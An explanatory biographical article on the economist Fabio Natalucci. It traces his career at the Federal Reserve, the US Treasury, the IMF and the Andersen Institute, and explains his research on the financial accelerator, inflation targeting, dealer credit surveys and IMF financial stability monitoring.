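# Fabio Natalucci: his career at the Federal Reserve and the IMF, and his work on financial stability

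## Training and posts from 1994 to 2026

Fabio M. Natalucci is an economist who studies how trouble in financial markets spreads to the rest of the economy. He spent about fifteen years on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, the Washington arm of the US central bank, and then several months at the US Treasury. By the spring of 2018 he was a Deputy Director at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to countries in difficulty. Since October 2024 he has led the Andersen Institute for Finance & Economics, a research body set up by the professional services firm Andersen.

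Natalucci's work matters to people who study financial stability mainly because of his IMF job. For about six years he directed the staff who produce the *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR), the IMF's twice-yearly assessment of risks in the world's financial system. He had earlier published research on credit and downturns, and some ideas from those academic models reappear in his later monitoring of actual markets.

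### Four terms

Financial stability is the ability of banks, funds and markets to keep lending, paying and trading through a shock. If share prices fall by a fifth in a week but companies can still draw on their credit lines and pay their staff, the system is stable in this sense, however much money shareholders have lost.

Leverage is the extent to which someone has bought assets with borrowed money, measured here as assets divided by net worth. A fund that has $10 million of its own, borrows $90 million and buys $100 million of bonds has a leverage of 10. If bond prices fall by 5 percent, the fund loses $5 million, half of its net worth, and its leverage rises to 19 ($95 million of bonds over $5 million of net worth). To get back to 10, it would have to sell $45 million of bonds and use the proceeds to repay debt. A fund with no debt would have lost 5 percent of its net worth and could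 have kept all its bonds.

A financial vulnerability is a weakness that makes a shock do more damage. Examples include high leverage and a fund that lets investors withdraw cash on any day but holds property loans that take months to sell, which becomes a problem when many investors want their money at once. Official monitoring concentrates on vulnerabilities because they are often visible beforehand, whereas shocks are hard to predict. In *Financial Stability*, an account of its work during 2016, the Federal Reserve described the aim as spotting "the buildup and propagation of vulnerabilities".

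Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and damages the wider economy. If the indebted bond fund is one of hundreds selling into the same market, their sales push prices down further. Banks holding the same bonds then take losses, and some cut lending to firms that owned no bonds.

### Rome, New York and the Federal Reserve

Natalucci earned a degree in economics from LUISS Guido Carli, a university in Rome, in 1994. He then earned an MA in 1998 and a PhD in 2001 from New York University, with a dissertation on exchange rate regimes and financial distress. He was an intern at the IMF in the summer of 1999, almost two decades before he returned as a manager. The dates of his degrees and internship come from the Federal Reserve's staff page *Fabio M. Natalucci*, last updated in March 2012.

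He joined the Board as an economist in 2001. By October 2008, a few weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, he was working in the Monetary and Financial Stability Section of the Division of Monetary Affairs. *Fabio M. Natalucci* (2008), an earlier version of his Federal Reserve staff page, lists his fields of interest as monetary policy and "Banking and Financial Institutions".

The Division of Monetary Affairs serves the Board and the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the group of Fed governors and regional Reserve Bank presidents that sets US interest rates. The division's director advises both bodies on monetary policy. According to a 2010 Fed statement reproduced by ForexLive, this advice covers open market operations, in which the Fed buys and sells securities, and the discount window, through which it lends to banks. The division's staff analyse markets and banks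 and brief the committee but do not vote.

Natalucci rose through the division's management. By March 2012 he was a Deputy Associate Director in the Program Direction section. The Federal Reserve staff list for that year has an assistant director and senior advisers in the same section, so it was probably the management group rather than a research team. He was an Associate Director by October 2014 and a Senior Associate Director by April 2016. Only the division's deputy directors and director ranked above him then. These dates come from documents that give his title, so the promotions may have come months earlier.

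Natalucci attended the Federal Open Market Committee's meeting of 28–29 October 2014, two weeks after a sudden swing in the market for US government bonds. On the morning of 15 October, yields on five- and ten-year Treasuries had dropped by as much as 0.3 percentage points in about an hour and then reversed most of the move, while the gap between buying and selling prices widened sharply. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2014), the staff concluded that shocks of this kind could undermine financial stability, but that the system looked able to absorb one of that size. Large banks had plenty of capital and ready cash, and borrowers outside the financial sector had fairly low leverage overall.

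Some of the evidence on leverage came from surveys of securities dealers, which finance investors. About a quarter of the dealers surveyed in June 2013 reported that hedge funds were using more leverage, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2013). Natalucci had co-written a 2010 paper on the survey's first results, but he is not on the attendance list for the meeting recorded in those minutes.

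In April 2016 the committee held a special session on a question closer to his own subject, whether a central bank should use interest rates to restrain financial risks or leave that to macroprudential tools. These are rules aimed at the financial system as a whole, such as higher capital requirements for banks during a credit boom. Most participants preferred macroprudential tools because they thought the harm to employment and inflation goals from using interest rates this way would usually outweigh the benefits. But they acknowledged that US regulators had few such tools, had not tried most of them, and shared responsibility across several agencies, so they did not entirely rule out using interest rates.

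Natalucci was present. Tobias Adrian of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who would soon be his superior at the IMF, also attended that session. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2016) attribute the briefings only to "the staff", so they don't show which side of the argument Natalucci took, if he took one. They do fit his official IMF biography, *Fabio Natalucci*, which describes his Fed work as research and current analysis on how monetary policy, financial regulation and financial stability affect one another.

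### The US Treasury, October 2016 to June 2017

From October 2016 to June 2017, Natalucci was Deputy Assistant Secretary for International Financial Stability and Regulation at the US Treasury, a senior post one rank below assistant secretary. He served under both the Obama and Trump administrations.

Most of the job concerned agreements with other countries. Natalucci represented the Treasury on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and led US engagement on regulatory cooperation in the G20, a forum of large economies whose leaders took up financial reform after the crisis of 2007–08. He also monitored vulnerabilities in global markets. The G20 created the FSB in 2009 as a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that watches for weaknesses in the global financial system and promotes common standards. According to a congressional hearing record, the main US representatives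 are the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

His duties also included coordinating the international reforms with the domestic ones. This was necessary because the FSB cannot make law, so an international standard takes effect only when each country writes it into its own rules. If one country sets a lower requirement than its neighbours, banks have a reason to move business there. In a speech on the G20's agenda, the U.S. Treasury named bank capital and leverage among the core areas of reform, along with resolution, the procedure for closing or restructuring a failing bank without a public rescue.

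Some later profiles are less precise about this role. The British economists' society SPE, for example, introduced him as having worked "at the Financial Stability Board". The IMF's description is more exact and probably more reliable. According to the IMF, he sat on the FSB for the Treasury, which is different from being on its staff.

It is less clear what he did straight after June 2017. The IMF describes him as a Senior Associate Director at the Fed before he joined the IMF, and lists his months at the Treasury separately. He may have been on a temporary posting from the Fed and then returned, but the biography gives no dates for a return.

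### The IMF, by March 2018 to 2024

No IMF document cited here gives the date Natalucci arrived, but the prefaces to the GFSR narrow it down. In the April issue of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2017), the Deputy Directors in charge were Peter Dattels and Dong He. A year later, in the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2018), they were Natalucci and Dong He. That issue used information available up to 30 March 2018. Natalucci was at the Treasury until June 2017, so he must have joined the IMF between that month and the end of March 2018, or a few days later. He probably joined some time before then, because directing a report of this size takes more than a few days.

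He was already a Deputy Director in that preface, so he seems to have joined at that rank, though he may have briefly held another title first. On 18 April 2018 he appeared with Adrian at the press briefing recorded in the IMF's *Transcript of Global Financial Stability Report Press Briefing* (2018). His first article on the IMF's blog did not appear until 15 November, so its date is not good evidence of when he started.

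The Monetary and Capital Markets Department, where Natalucci worked, monitors financial markets and produces the GFSR. It also covers monetary policy, financial regulation and the handling of failing banks, and it advises member countries on running central banks, supervising lenders and managing public debt, according to the IMF's *Tobias Adrian* (2025). On his CV, Adrian puts the department's staff at about 400 and its budget at about $150 million.

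Adrian, whose full title is Financial Counsellor and Director, headed the department throughout Natalucci's time there. The IMF (2016) announced in November 2016 that Christine Lagarde, then its managing director, had chosen Adrian to succeed José Viñals. He was due to start in January 2017, according to IMFS (2016), a research institute in Frankfurt where he was a fellow.

Several people have held the title of Deputy Director in this department, each with their own portfolio. Marina Moretti's covers financial supervision and regulation and crisis preparation, according to *Marina Moretti*, a profile by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Ratna Sahay's covered monetary policy, exchange rates and rules on capital flows, according to New York Encounter's *Ratna Sahay*.

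Natalucci was responsible for monitoring global financial markets and assessing systemic risk, which included overseeing the GFSR. He also followed sustainable finance, the raising of private money for climate and environmental purposes. An October 2018 podcast, the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2018), introduced him as head of the team that writes the report's overview chapter. By the following spring he no longer shared direction of the report with another Deputy Director; the preface to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2019) names only him at that rank.

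Natalucci directed the report but was not its author in the ordinary sense. According to the April 2018 preface, Adrian had general charge, the two Deputy Directors and two division chiefs directed the project, and fifty named individuals contributed. The preface includes a warning not to attribute the views, which are those of the IMF's staff, to the Executive Directors who represent member governments. Not every sentence is Natalucci's personal opinion either, but he can fairly take credit or blame for the direction of the work.

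His signed blog posts are better evidence of his own views, though all forty listed on the IMF's author page have at least one co-author. Adrian co-wrote eighteen of them. The last, published on 22 July 2024, was a piece with Adrian and Jason Wu on emerging-market currencies.

The only evidence of when he left is that blog post and Andersen's 23 October 2024 announcement of his new position, which described his IMF service in the past tense. Neither the announcement nor the IMF's biography gives a leaving date. He most likely left between late July and late October, though the post could have been published after he left.

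### The Andersen Institute, from October 2024

Andersen launched the institute and named Natalucci its chief executive on the same day, according to the firm's *Fabio Natalucci Appointed as the CEO of the Institute* (2024). Mark Vorsatz, Andersen's chairman and chief executive, chairs the advisory board, whose members include the Nobel laureate Myron Scholes and Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank. The institute studies how broad changes, such as AI and rising public debt, affect markets and businesses.

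At the IMF, Natalucci's staff wrote about risks for an institution owned by governments. He now works at the institute, whose economists Vorsatz calls independent, but the firm also expects their research to help its clients and presents the institute as a way of reaching senior executives. This doesn't justify dismissing what Natalucci has written since the move, but it is a reason to distinguish it from his IMF work.

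Online pages differ on his current title. Andersen's biography, *Fabio Natalucci*, lists him as the institute's chief executive and a Managing Director of Andersen. Economic Policy's page, *Faboio Natalucci*, misspells his first name but gives the same institute post. The IMF's author page still describes him as a Deputy Director, a job he had left by October 2024.

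## Research at the Federal Reserve on credit and financial crises

Natalucci's staff page at the Federal Reserve lists nine papers besides his dissertation. He co-wrote all nine, so it is hard to tell which ideas were his. But the papers on financial crises, inflation targeting and dealer credit each carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and not the Board's, which makes them a better guide to his thinking than anything the Fed published as an institution.

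Natalucci's work on crises began before he joined the Fed. *External Constraints on Monetary Policy and The Financial Accelerator* was first written in June 2000, when he was still at New York University, according to a February 2001 draft (Gertler, Gilchrist and Natalucci, 2001). His dissertation title also contains the phrase "External Constraints on Monetary Policy". A working paper followed in 2003 and a journal article in 2007. The three economists wanted to know why countries that defend a fixed exchange rate during a financial crisis tend to suffer so badly.

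### The financial accelerator

The financial accelerator is the mechanism by which falling asset values weaken borrowers, raise their cost of credit and deepen a downturn. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist set out a version of it in 1999. In *External Constraints on Monetary Policy and the Financial Accelerator* (2007), Gertler, Gilchrist and Natalucci extended it to a small economy that trades with and borrows from the rest of the world.

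Firms in the model buy machines and buildings partly with their own money and partly with debt. A lender can't see how well a project has turned out unless it pays for an audit. This audit represents the cost of a bankruptcy and is set at 12 percent of whatever the project earned. The lender passes the expected cost on to borrowers as an external finance premium, the extra amount a firm pays to borrow instead of using its own funds. The premium is small for a firm with plenty of its own money in a project, because it seldom defaults, and larger for one that has borrowed nearly everything.

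In simplified notation, the key equation is:

E[R] = (1 + χ(B/N)) × E[F]

R is the return on new capital and F is the real interest rate on safe borrowing, both written as gross returns (1.04 for 4 percent). E means the expected value, B is the firm's debt, N is its net worth and χ is the external finance premium. The premium is zero for a firm without debt and rises without limit as B/N grows. The authors measure leverage as B/N, which is one less than assets divided by net worth.

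Firms invest until the expected return on the next machine just covers the cost of borrowing, which combines the safe interest rate and the premium. If the safe rate is 4 percent and the premium is 3.5 percent, its normal level in the model, a new machine must earn about 7.6 percent (1.035 × 1.04 = 1.076). If the premium rises to 5 percent, the machine must earn 9.2 percent, and firms no longer go ahead with a project expected to earn 8 percent, even though neither the project nor the safe rate has changed.

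Asset prices affect the premium through net worth. A firm with assets of 200 and debt of 100 has a net worth of 100 and leverage, measured as assets over net worth, of 2.0. If asset prices fall by 10 percent, the assets are worth 180 but the firm still owes 100, so its net worth drops to 80 and its leverage rises to 2.25. The firm now pays a higher premium and buys fewer machines. When many firms do this at once, demand for capital drops and its price falls again. A second fall of 5 percent would leave this firm with assets of 171, net worth of 71 and leverage of about 2.4. Together, the two falls would reduce asset prices by 14.5 percent and the firm's net worth by 29 percent.

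The percentage fall in net worth equals the percentage fall in asset prices multiplied by leverage, so more debt means a larger loss, as with the indebted bond fund earlier.

A central bank can interrupt the process by cutting interest rates, which supports asset prices and therefore net worth. It may not be free to cut rates if it has promised to hold an exchange rate.

### Testing the model on Korea

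South Korea's crisis of 1997–98 is the paper's test case. In October 1997, after a downgrade of the country's credit rating, investors pulled their money out. The extra interest that Korea paid on its foreign borrowing rose from about 1 to 6 percentage points within two months. To defend the won, the central bank let the overnight interest rate climb by about 12 points. The gap between corporate and government bond yields widened by 9 points, and share prices fell by a third. Then the central bank gave up the fixed exchange rate, and the won lost almost half its value.

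Gertler and colleagues recreated this sequence in the model. They set some parameters from Korean averages for 1990–2002, such as the ratio of exports to GDP, and others from earlier research. They then raised the country's borrowing premium by 5 percentage points, roughly the rise seen in Korea. In the simulation, the central bank starts with a fixed exchange rate and abandons it after two quarters. Until then, firms and households think there is a 10 percent chance of this happening in any quarter.

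| | Korea | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −12% | −13% |
| Investment | −45% | −35% |
| Consumption | −15% | −9% |
| Output per worker | −5% | −3% |
| Net exports (share of GDP) | +15 points | +14 points |
| Real exchange rate | −40% | −10% |

The output figure is the most impressive because the authors did not choose the shock to produce it. The model clearly fails to match the exchange rate. The authors acknowledge this but are not very concerned, because the model gets net exports about right. They attribute much of the consumption gap to cars and other durable goods, which the Korean data include and the model leaves out.

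Gertler, Gilchrist and Natalucci measured the financial accelerator's contribution by simulating the same crisis with the external finance premium fixed at zero. Output, investment and employment then fell by less than half as much, so they attribute roughly half of the downturn to the accelerator. Their 2003 working paper, *External Constraints on Monetary Policy and the Financial Accelerator*, gave a similar estimate. It reported a 14 percent drop in Korean output and put the accelerator's share at "nearly half".

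This estimate of "half" comes from comparing simulations of Korea with and without credit problems, and the second case was never observed. It also depends on how indebted the model's firms are. The authors set debt at 1.1 times net worth, which they call conservative. Korean manufacturers owed 3.9 times their equity in 1997, and the thirty largest conglomerates owed 5.2 times. More debt in the model would probably have made the accelerator stronger, so the debt assumption does not appear to inflate the estimate.

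Productivity drops sharply in most financial crises, and some economists, including V.V. Chari, had suggested that the drop might cause the slump rather than result from it. Gertler, Gilchrist and Natalucci replied that much of the drop is a measurement error. When orders fall, firms leave machines idle, but the statistics still count those machines as if they were running, so each one seems to produce less. Korean electricity use, a common proxy for how heavily machines are used, fell by almost 14 percent, and the use of capital in the model fell by about 12 percent. With idle machines and fixed overhead costs included, the model produces an 8 percent fall in measured productivity, against an outside estimate of 7 percent for Korea. This shows that credit trouble alone could have produced the pattern, but it doesn't prove that nothing else reduced productivity. Chari, who was a discussant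 of the paper at a conference of the Bank for International Settlements, began his *Comment on Gertler, Gilchrist and Natalucci* by calling it "a first class demonstration of the best of modern macroeconomics".

### Fixed and floating exchange rates

Investors who can move money freely will hold a country's bonds only if the interest rate there covers the foreign rate, the country's risk premium and any fall they expect in the currency. If everyone believes a fixed exchange rate will hold, the expected fall is zero. A 5-point rise in the risk premium then raises domestic interest rates by the full 5 points, just as the economy is weakening. If investors doubt the fixed rate will hold, interest rates rise further, because investors also want compensation for a possible devaluation.

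With a floating exchange rate, the currency absorbs part of the shock by falling at once, which helps exporters and briefly raises inflation. The central bank in the model raises interest rates only modestly in response, so asset prices and net worth fall less.

Gertler and colleagues compared the policies by calculating how much consumption people would give up, as a one-time loss, to avoid the crisis. They would give up 12.1 percent of a year's consumption under a floating exchange rate, 16.4 percent if the country starts with a fixed rate and abandons it, as Korea did, and 20.5 percent if it keeps the fixed rate.

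Many borrowers in emerging markets owe dollars, and other economists had argued for this reason that a fixed exchange rate might be safer. If the firm with assets of 200 has its debt of 100 in dollars, and the dollar becomes 25 percent more expensive, the firm owes 125 in local money. Its net worth falls to 75 and its leverage rises to almost 2.7, even though its assets are still worth 200.

Only about a quarter of Korean bank liabilities were in foreign currency, so the main simulations assume that all debt is in won. The authors also simulated the opposite case, with all debt in foreign currency. Investment under a floating rate then fell about twice as far as before. Output still fell less than under a fixed rate, because the high interest rates needed to hold the exchange rate lowered asset prices, which reduced net worth more than the depreciation did.

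This answer is less secure than the rest of the paper. The damage from dollar debt depends on how far the currency falls, and the model predicts the exchange rate worse than anything else. In its simulation of Korea, the real depreciation is about 10 percent, but the actual figure was 40 percent. A currency that floated from the start might have fallen less than one whose peg collapsed, but the model can't show whether it would have. For a country with mostly dollar debt and a currency likely to lose half its value, the case for floating is weaker than the simulation implies.

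Natalucci and his co-authors also acknowledge that a government with its budget out of control may not be trusted to control inflation. In their model, the central bank with a floating exchange rate follows a rule for controlling inflation, and everyone fully believes it will stick to that rule. They note that fixed exchange rates have a credibility problem too, since they rarely last, and leave the question to future research.

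### Do inflation targets earn trust?

Under inflation targeting, a central bank announces a number for inflation, such as 2 percent, and commits to reaching it. Korea adopted this policy in 1998, replacing its exchange rate target. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Inflation Targeting*, by Levin, Natalucci and Piger, examined whether the public believes such announcements. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published the study in 2004, when Natalucci was an economist in the Board's Division of International Finance.

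The study compares five countries with inflation targets (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom) with seven without them (the United States, Japan, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands). The test of expectations uses twice-yearly surveys from 1994 to 2003, in which professional forecasters predicted inflation up to ten years ahead. This test excludes Denmark for lack of data and uses a single average for the four euro countries.

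If people trust an inflation target, missing it for a year or two should not change the inflation they expect a decade later. Levin and colleagues measured how much inflation forecasts changed when average inflation over the previous three years changed. In countries without targets, a rise of 1 percentage point in past inflation went with a rise of 0.24 points in the forecast for six to ten years ahead, compared with 0.01 points in countries with targets. The standard errors are 0.08 and 0.05, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Leaving out Japan, whose economy was unusual in those years, did not change the 0.24 figure.

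Inflation also returned to normal sooner in the countries with targets. Nearly half of a shock to core inflation, which excludes food and energy, faded within one quarter there, but this took four quarters elsewhere. Even so, inflation varied more in all five countries with targets than in the United States, Japan, Denmark or the euro area, apparently because the shocks were larger. Long-run forecasts were no steadier in these countries either, and the authors suggest that speculation about Sweden or Britain joining the euro may have moved them.

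Ball and Sheridan's *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2003), a well-known paper from the same period, is much less favourable to inflation targets. It compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that did not. Average inflation fell further in the seven, but it had also started higher. If inflation falls from 8 percent to 2 in one country and from 4 percent to 2 in another, the drop is three times as large in the first, but both end at the same rate, and the target may have had nothing to do with it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. After allowing for the starting point, Ball and Sheridan found no evidence that targets improved inflation, output or interest rates.

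The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ball and Sheridan looked mainly at economic results, where Levin and colleagues also found little benefit apart from the faster return to normal. On expectations, Ball and Sheridan examined forecasts one year ahead, and neither paper found a statistically significant difference at that horizon. Levin and colleagues found a difference only in forecasts five or more years ahead, where a long-run target should matter most.

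Regression to the mean does not easily explain that gap, because the gap comes from how forecasts responded within a single period, not from a comparison of inflation before and after targets were adopted. But the data begin in 1994, when all five countries already had targets, so they cannot show whether long-run forecasts there were less sensitive even before the targets. The authors also concede that many of the five are small, open economies, whose inflation may behave differently for other reasons. The study therefore supports a link between targets and steadier long-run expectations, but it does not firmly support the claim that the targets caused the steadiness.

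Economists still disagree about this. Petra Geraats of Cambridge objects that Ball and Sheridan's tests are too weak "to distinguish an oasis from a mirage", so finding no effect in twenty countries is poor evidence that there is none. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, a more recent review, is closer to Ball and Sheridan's view, concluding that the credit inflation targets receive for low inflation "has run ahead of the evidence".

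Levin and colleagues were cautious about the effects of inflation targeting in emerging markets. In Korea, Mexico and other countries, long-run inflation forecasts were already falling before targets were adopted, and adoption produced no sudden drop. Korea brought its short-term real interest rate down from nearly 12 percent to 2.6 percent in the year it adopted a target, while inflation stayed under control. That is consistent with the trust assumed in the crisis model, though the worldwide fall in inflation at the time probably helped.

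### A survey of the dealers who lend to hedge funds

Before 2008, the Fed had no figure for the debt in much of the financial system. Hedge funds and other investors had borrowed heavily from securities dealers. Eichner and Natalucci (2010) explain in *Capturing the Evolution of Dealer Credit Terms Related to Securities Financing* that there was little or no systematic data on the terms of this lending. Those terms had loosened in the years before the crisis, and hardly anyone outside the dealers could see it.

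Lending terms limit a fund's leverage. When a fund borrows against bonds, the dealer lends less than the bonds are worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a haircut of 10 percent, a fund needs $10 million of its own money to hold $100 million of bonds, so its leverage can reach 10. A 5 percent haircut doubles that limit to 20. If haircuts shrink a little every few months, the system can become far more fragile without any bank reporting a problem.

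The Fed responded by creating the Senior Credit Officer Opinion Survey on Dealer Financing Terms, modeled on a survey of bank lending that it has run since 1964. Every quarter the Fed asks the people in charge of credit risk at about twenty large dealers whether they have tightened or loosened their terms, and why. The original version had 47 standard questions. Some were about types of client, such as hedge funds, insurers and ordinary companies. Others were about derivatives traded privately between two parties, or loans against particular securities. The Fed also asks about disputes over what a security is worth, because a rise in these had been an early sign of stress in the crisis.

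The survey's answers are mostly "tighter", "looser" or "unchanged", not amounts. Eichner and Natalucci defend this choice on the grounds that credit terms have many parts, which differ by client and product, and that a fixed set of numbers would soon be out of date as the market changed. As a result, the survey gives the direction of change but not the level of leverage. With twenty dealers, a shift by five of them is a quarter of the sample, and the authors warn against reading much into small changes.

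The first survey, in June 2010, showed credit beginning to loosen again. On balance, a quarter of dealers had eased conditions such as haircuts for hedge funds over the previous three months, most often because of competition from other dealers. Almost two-thirds reported that hedge funds were pushing harder for better terms. The Fed also asked dealers to compare their terms with those at the end of 2006, and all but one replied that their terms for hedge funds were still tighter.

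The Federal Reserve has published the survey every quarter since June 2010, most recently as the *Senior Credit Officer Opinion Survey, September 2026* (2026). The survey now has 79 standard questions, some directly about clients' leverage. In the *June 2026 Senior Credit Officer Opinion Survey on Dealer Financing Terms* (2026), dealers reported that leverage was basically unchanged, though about a third said that hedge funds were pressing harder for better terms.

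Each survey can also include questions on a current concern. In June 2026 these covered private credit, which consists of loans that nonbank lenders make directly to companies and that are not traded on public markets. Half of the dealers financed firms that collect these loans to bundle and sell to investors. On balance, about a third of these dealers had increased this financing over the past year, and a fifth had tightened its terms. Their most common reasons for tightening were that the loans had become riskier and harder to value.

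## The Global Financial Stability Report and its warnings

At the IMF, Natalucci directed global financial monitoring, and the results appeared in the Global Financial Stability Report. This work was similar to the Fed's dealer survey, which covers about twenty firms in one country, but it used far more indicators.

### How the IMF produces the report

The IMF launched the GFSR in 2002, after several crises in emerging markets and the collapse of technology shares. Adrian, Natalucci and Mahvash Qureshi reviewed its history in *From 1980s Debt Crisis to Crypto Era, Financial Stability Monitoring is Always Evolving* (2022). The report comes out every April and October. Its first chapter assesses current risks in markets, banks and funds, and the others each analyse a single subject.

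The IMF often releases the report's chapters over a couple of weeks. In October 2021 it released a chapter on crypto assets on the 1st, one on green investment funds on the 4th and the main report on the 12th, according to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2021* (2021). Natalucci co-wrote blog posts on the crypto and green fund chapters, each published the same day as its chapter.

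The Executive Directors discuss the staff's draft before publication. For the October 2019 issue, they met on 3 October and offered comments and suggestions, according to the IMF. On 16 October, Adrian and Natalucci published a blog post to accompany the issue.

Natalucci's role varied by chapter. He seems to have been most involved in the first chapter, and his name comes first in the staff credits for the April 2020 version, Natalucci and Ilyina (2020). Antoshin, Piontek and six colleagues wrote a chapter on corporate debt "under the guidance of" Natalucci and Anna Ilyina. Cortes, Diaby and seven colleagues wrote the April 2024 chapter on private credit under Charles Cohen. Natalucci is not in its credits, though he co-wrote the blog post about it.

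### The 2019 monitoring framework

In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked economists at the London School of Economics why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. *Monitoring Global Financial Stability* (2019), a short account of the IMF's method by Tobias Adrian, Dong He, Nellie Liang and Natalucci, begins with her question. The same four economists wrote the full version as a paper.

*A Monitoring Framework for Global Financial Stability* (2019) focuses on vulnerabilities, as the Fed does, because shocks are hard to predict. When borrowing is cheap and markets are calm, investors pay more for the same assets, and banks and funds take on more debt. A later shock does more damage, partly through the financial accelerator and partly through forced sales by indebted firms.

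The danger is greatest when assets are expensive and their owners have also borrowed heavily. High prices alone are less dangerous. When US technology shares collapsed in 2000, the recession was modest because the fall did little harm to banks and other lenders.

To track this, IMF staff fill in two tables for each country or region. One lists markets, such as corporate bonds and housing, with signs that prices are too high or that trading has become difficult. The other lists types of borrower and lender. Some of its entries are:

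| | Leverage | Mismatch between assets and funding | Links to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Capital, stress test results | Short-term wholesale funding | Loans between banks |
| Nonbank financial institutions | Haircuts, margin credit | Open-end funds with hard-to-sell assets | Claims on banks |
| Households | Debt relative to GDP | Loans with adjustable rates | Effects of home foreclosures |

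The staff compare each indicator with its own history and mark the ones that look unusually high. Haircuts are among the lending terms that Natalucci's dealer survey began tracking in 2010.

These tables don't combine the indicators into one overall measure of risk. High corporate debt and weak lending standards are signs of danger, but a finance minister can't tell from them how bad a recession might be. Many countries also lack the data to fill in every cell. The indicators would have flagged high household debt in the United States before 2008, but this is an easy test, since they were chosen after years of research on that crisis.

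### Growth-at-risk

To get a single number, the IMF uses growth-at-risk, a low percentile, usually the fifth, of the forecast distribution of economic growth given current financial conditions. An ordinary regression estimates average growth, while a quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile. In a simple version:

Q₅(growth over the next year) = a + b × FCI + c × current growth

Q₅ is the fifth percentile. FCI is an index of financial conditions that rises when money becomes more expensive or harder to raise. The estimation penalises an error 19 times as heavily when growth is below the line as when it is above. This pulls the line down until only about one observation in twenty lies below it.

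Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = −0.5, b = −2 and c = 0.5, and that the economy is growing at 3 percent. When the index is at 0, the fifth percentile is 1 percent. If the index rises to 1, the fifth percentile falls to −1 percent. In a similar equation for the median, with a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0.5, the same rise lowers the median from 3 to 2.5 percent. The rise in the index therefore hardly changes the central forecast but makes the bad outcomes much worse.

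A fifth-percentile forecast of −1 percent means there is a 5 percent chance that growth will be below −1 percent. It is neither a prediction that the economy will shrink nor a worst-case estimate.

The IMF's fuller version also includes inflation, credit growth and a marker for credit booms. *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk* (Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues, 2018) estimates this relationship for 11 advanced economies and finds that financial conditions affect the fifth percentile of growth more than the median or the upper percentiles. Easy conditions reduce the risk of very weak growth over the next year but increase it two or three years ahead, probably because people borrow more in the meantime. A central bank that cuts interest rates to support growth may therefore increase the risk of a later downturn.

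Adrian and other economists, not Natalucci, developed this measure at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026). The IMF set out the method in October 2017 and first used a global version in April 2018, in the first issue of the GFSR to list Natalucci as a Deputy Director.

### Do financial conditions predict bad recessions?

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, doubt that growth-at-risk gives useful warnings. Financial indicators get worse in a downturn, but so do employment and business surveys. A financial index may therefore seem to predict growth when it only contains information already in the other data.

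To check this, they split US financial data into a part shared with the rest of the economy and a purely financial part. They then forecast each quarter from 1984 to 2019 using only earlier data. Adding the purely financial part barely improved forecasts one or four quarters ahead, and none of the models predicted the 2008 recession. The models could estimate average growth reasonably well, but not the risk of extreme outcomes. Results for twelve other advanced economies were similar. In Brookings' *When is growth at risk?* (2020), a summary of the research, Lucrezia Reichlin said that investors price the risk of a recession "only once they see it".

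Liang, one of Natalucci's co-authors on the 2019 framework, replied in a comment printed with the paper. She used an index of economic activity that contains no financial data, and a financial index with the effects of economic activity removed. She still found that tighter financial conditions lowered the fifth percentile of next quarter's growth more than the median. She thought the critics had made it too hard for financial data to add anything, because their measure of the general economy already included financial data. Reichlin answered that in separate work she had used the same index as Adrian's earlier research and still got poor forecasts.

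Both results can be true because Liang fitted her lines to the whole period, including the crises, while the critics' models had to forecast without knowing what came next. A pattern can be visible in hindsight but rest on too few crises to help much with forecasting, and Liang acknowledged that she had few observations from times of severe stress. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) tests separately, for the G7 countries, whether financial indicators improve forecasts and whether a model that omits them is detectably wrong.

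Mark Gertler, Natalucci's co-author on the Korean crisis model, found the critics' forecasting results convincing. He noted that financial crises followed 4.9 percent of credit booms, compared with 2.8 percent of other periods, so a regulator who expected a crisis after every boom would be wrong about 19 times out of 20. But he argued that regulators should prepare the financial system for shocks they can't predict. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also think it may be worthwhile to limit financial vulnerabilities, because they probably make recessions worse.

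The criticism therefore weakens growth-at-risk more than it weakens the tables of vulnerabilities, which do not depend on predicting when a recession will start. A growth-at-risk estimate quoted to one decimal place seems more precise than the evidence allows. However, the forecasting test went only four quarters ahead, so it doesn't show whether easy conditions raise risk two or three years later. Adrian has continued to revise the method, and in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) he, Sasaki and Wang object that existing approaches assume the shape of the extreme tail stays constant. They propose an alternative that predicted better in simulations.

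### Leveraged lending, November 2018

A leveraged loan is a loan, usually arranged by a group of banks, to a company that already has a lot of debt or a weak credit rating. In *Sounding the Alarm on Leveraged Lending*, Adrian, Natalucci and Piontek (2018) warned that the $1.3 trillion market for these loans had become a possible source of systemic risk. New loans reached a record $788 billion in 2017, above the pre-crisis peak of $762 billion in 2007. More than half of the borrowing in 2018 paid for takeovers, dividends and share buybacks.

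They worried as much about the terms of the loans as about the amounts. Covenants are promises in a loan contract, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. If a borrower breaks one, the lender can step in before the borrower misses a payment. Up to 80 percent of new loans arranged for nonbank lenders now had few covenants, compared with about 30 percent in 2007. Lenders were recovering 69 percent of the value of loans that defaulted, down from 82 percent before the crisis.

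Regulators had already tried to limit banks' exposure, but this had helped move the lending to funds and other investors outside the regulators' reach. The three economists urged policymakers to develop new tools to deal with weak lending standards, but did not specify what the tools should be.

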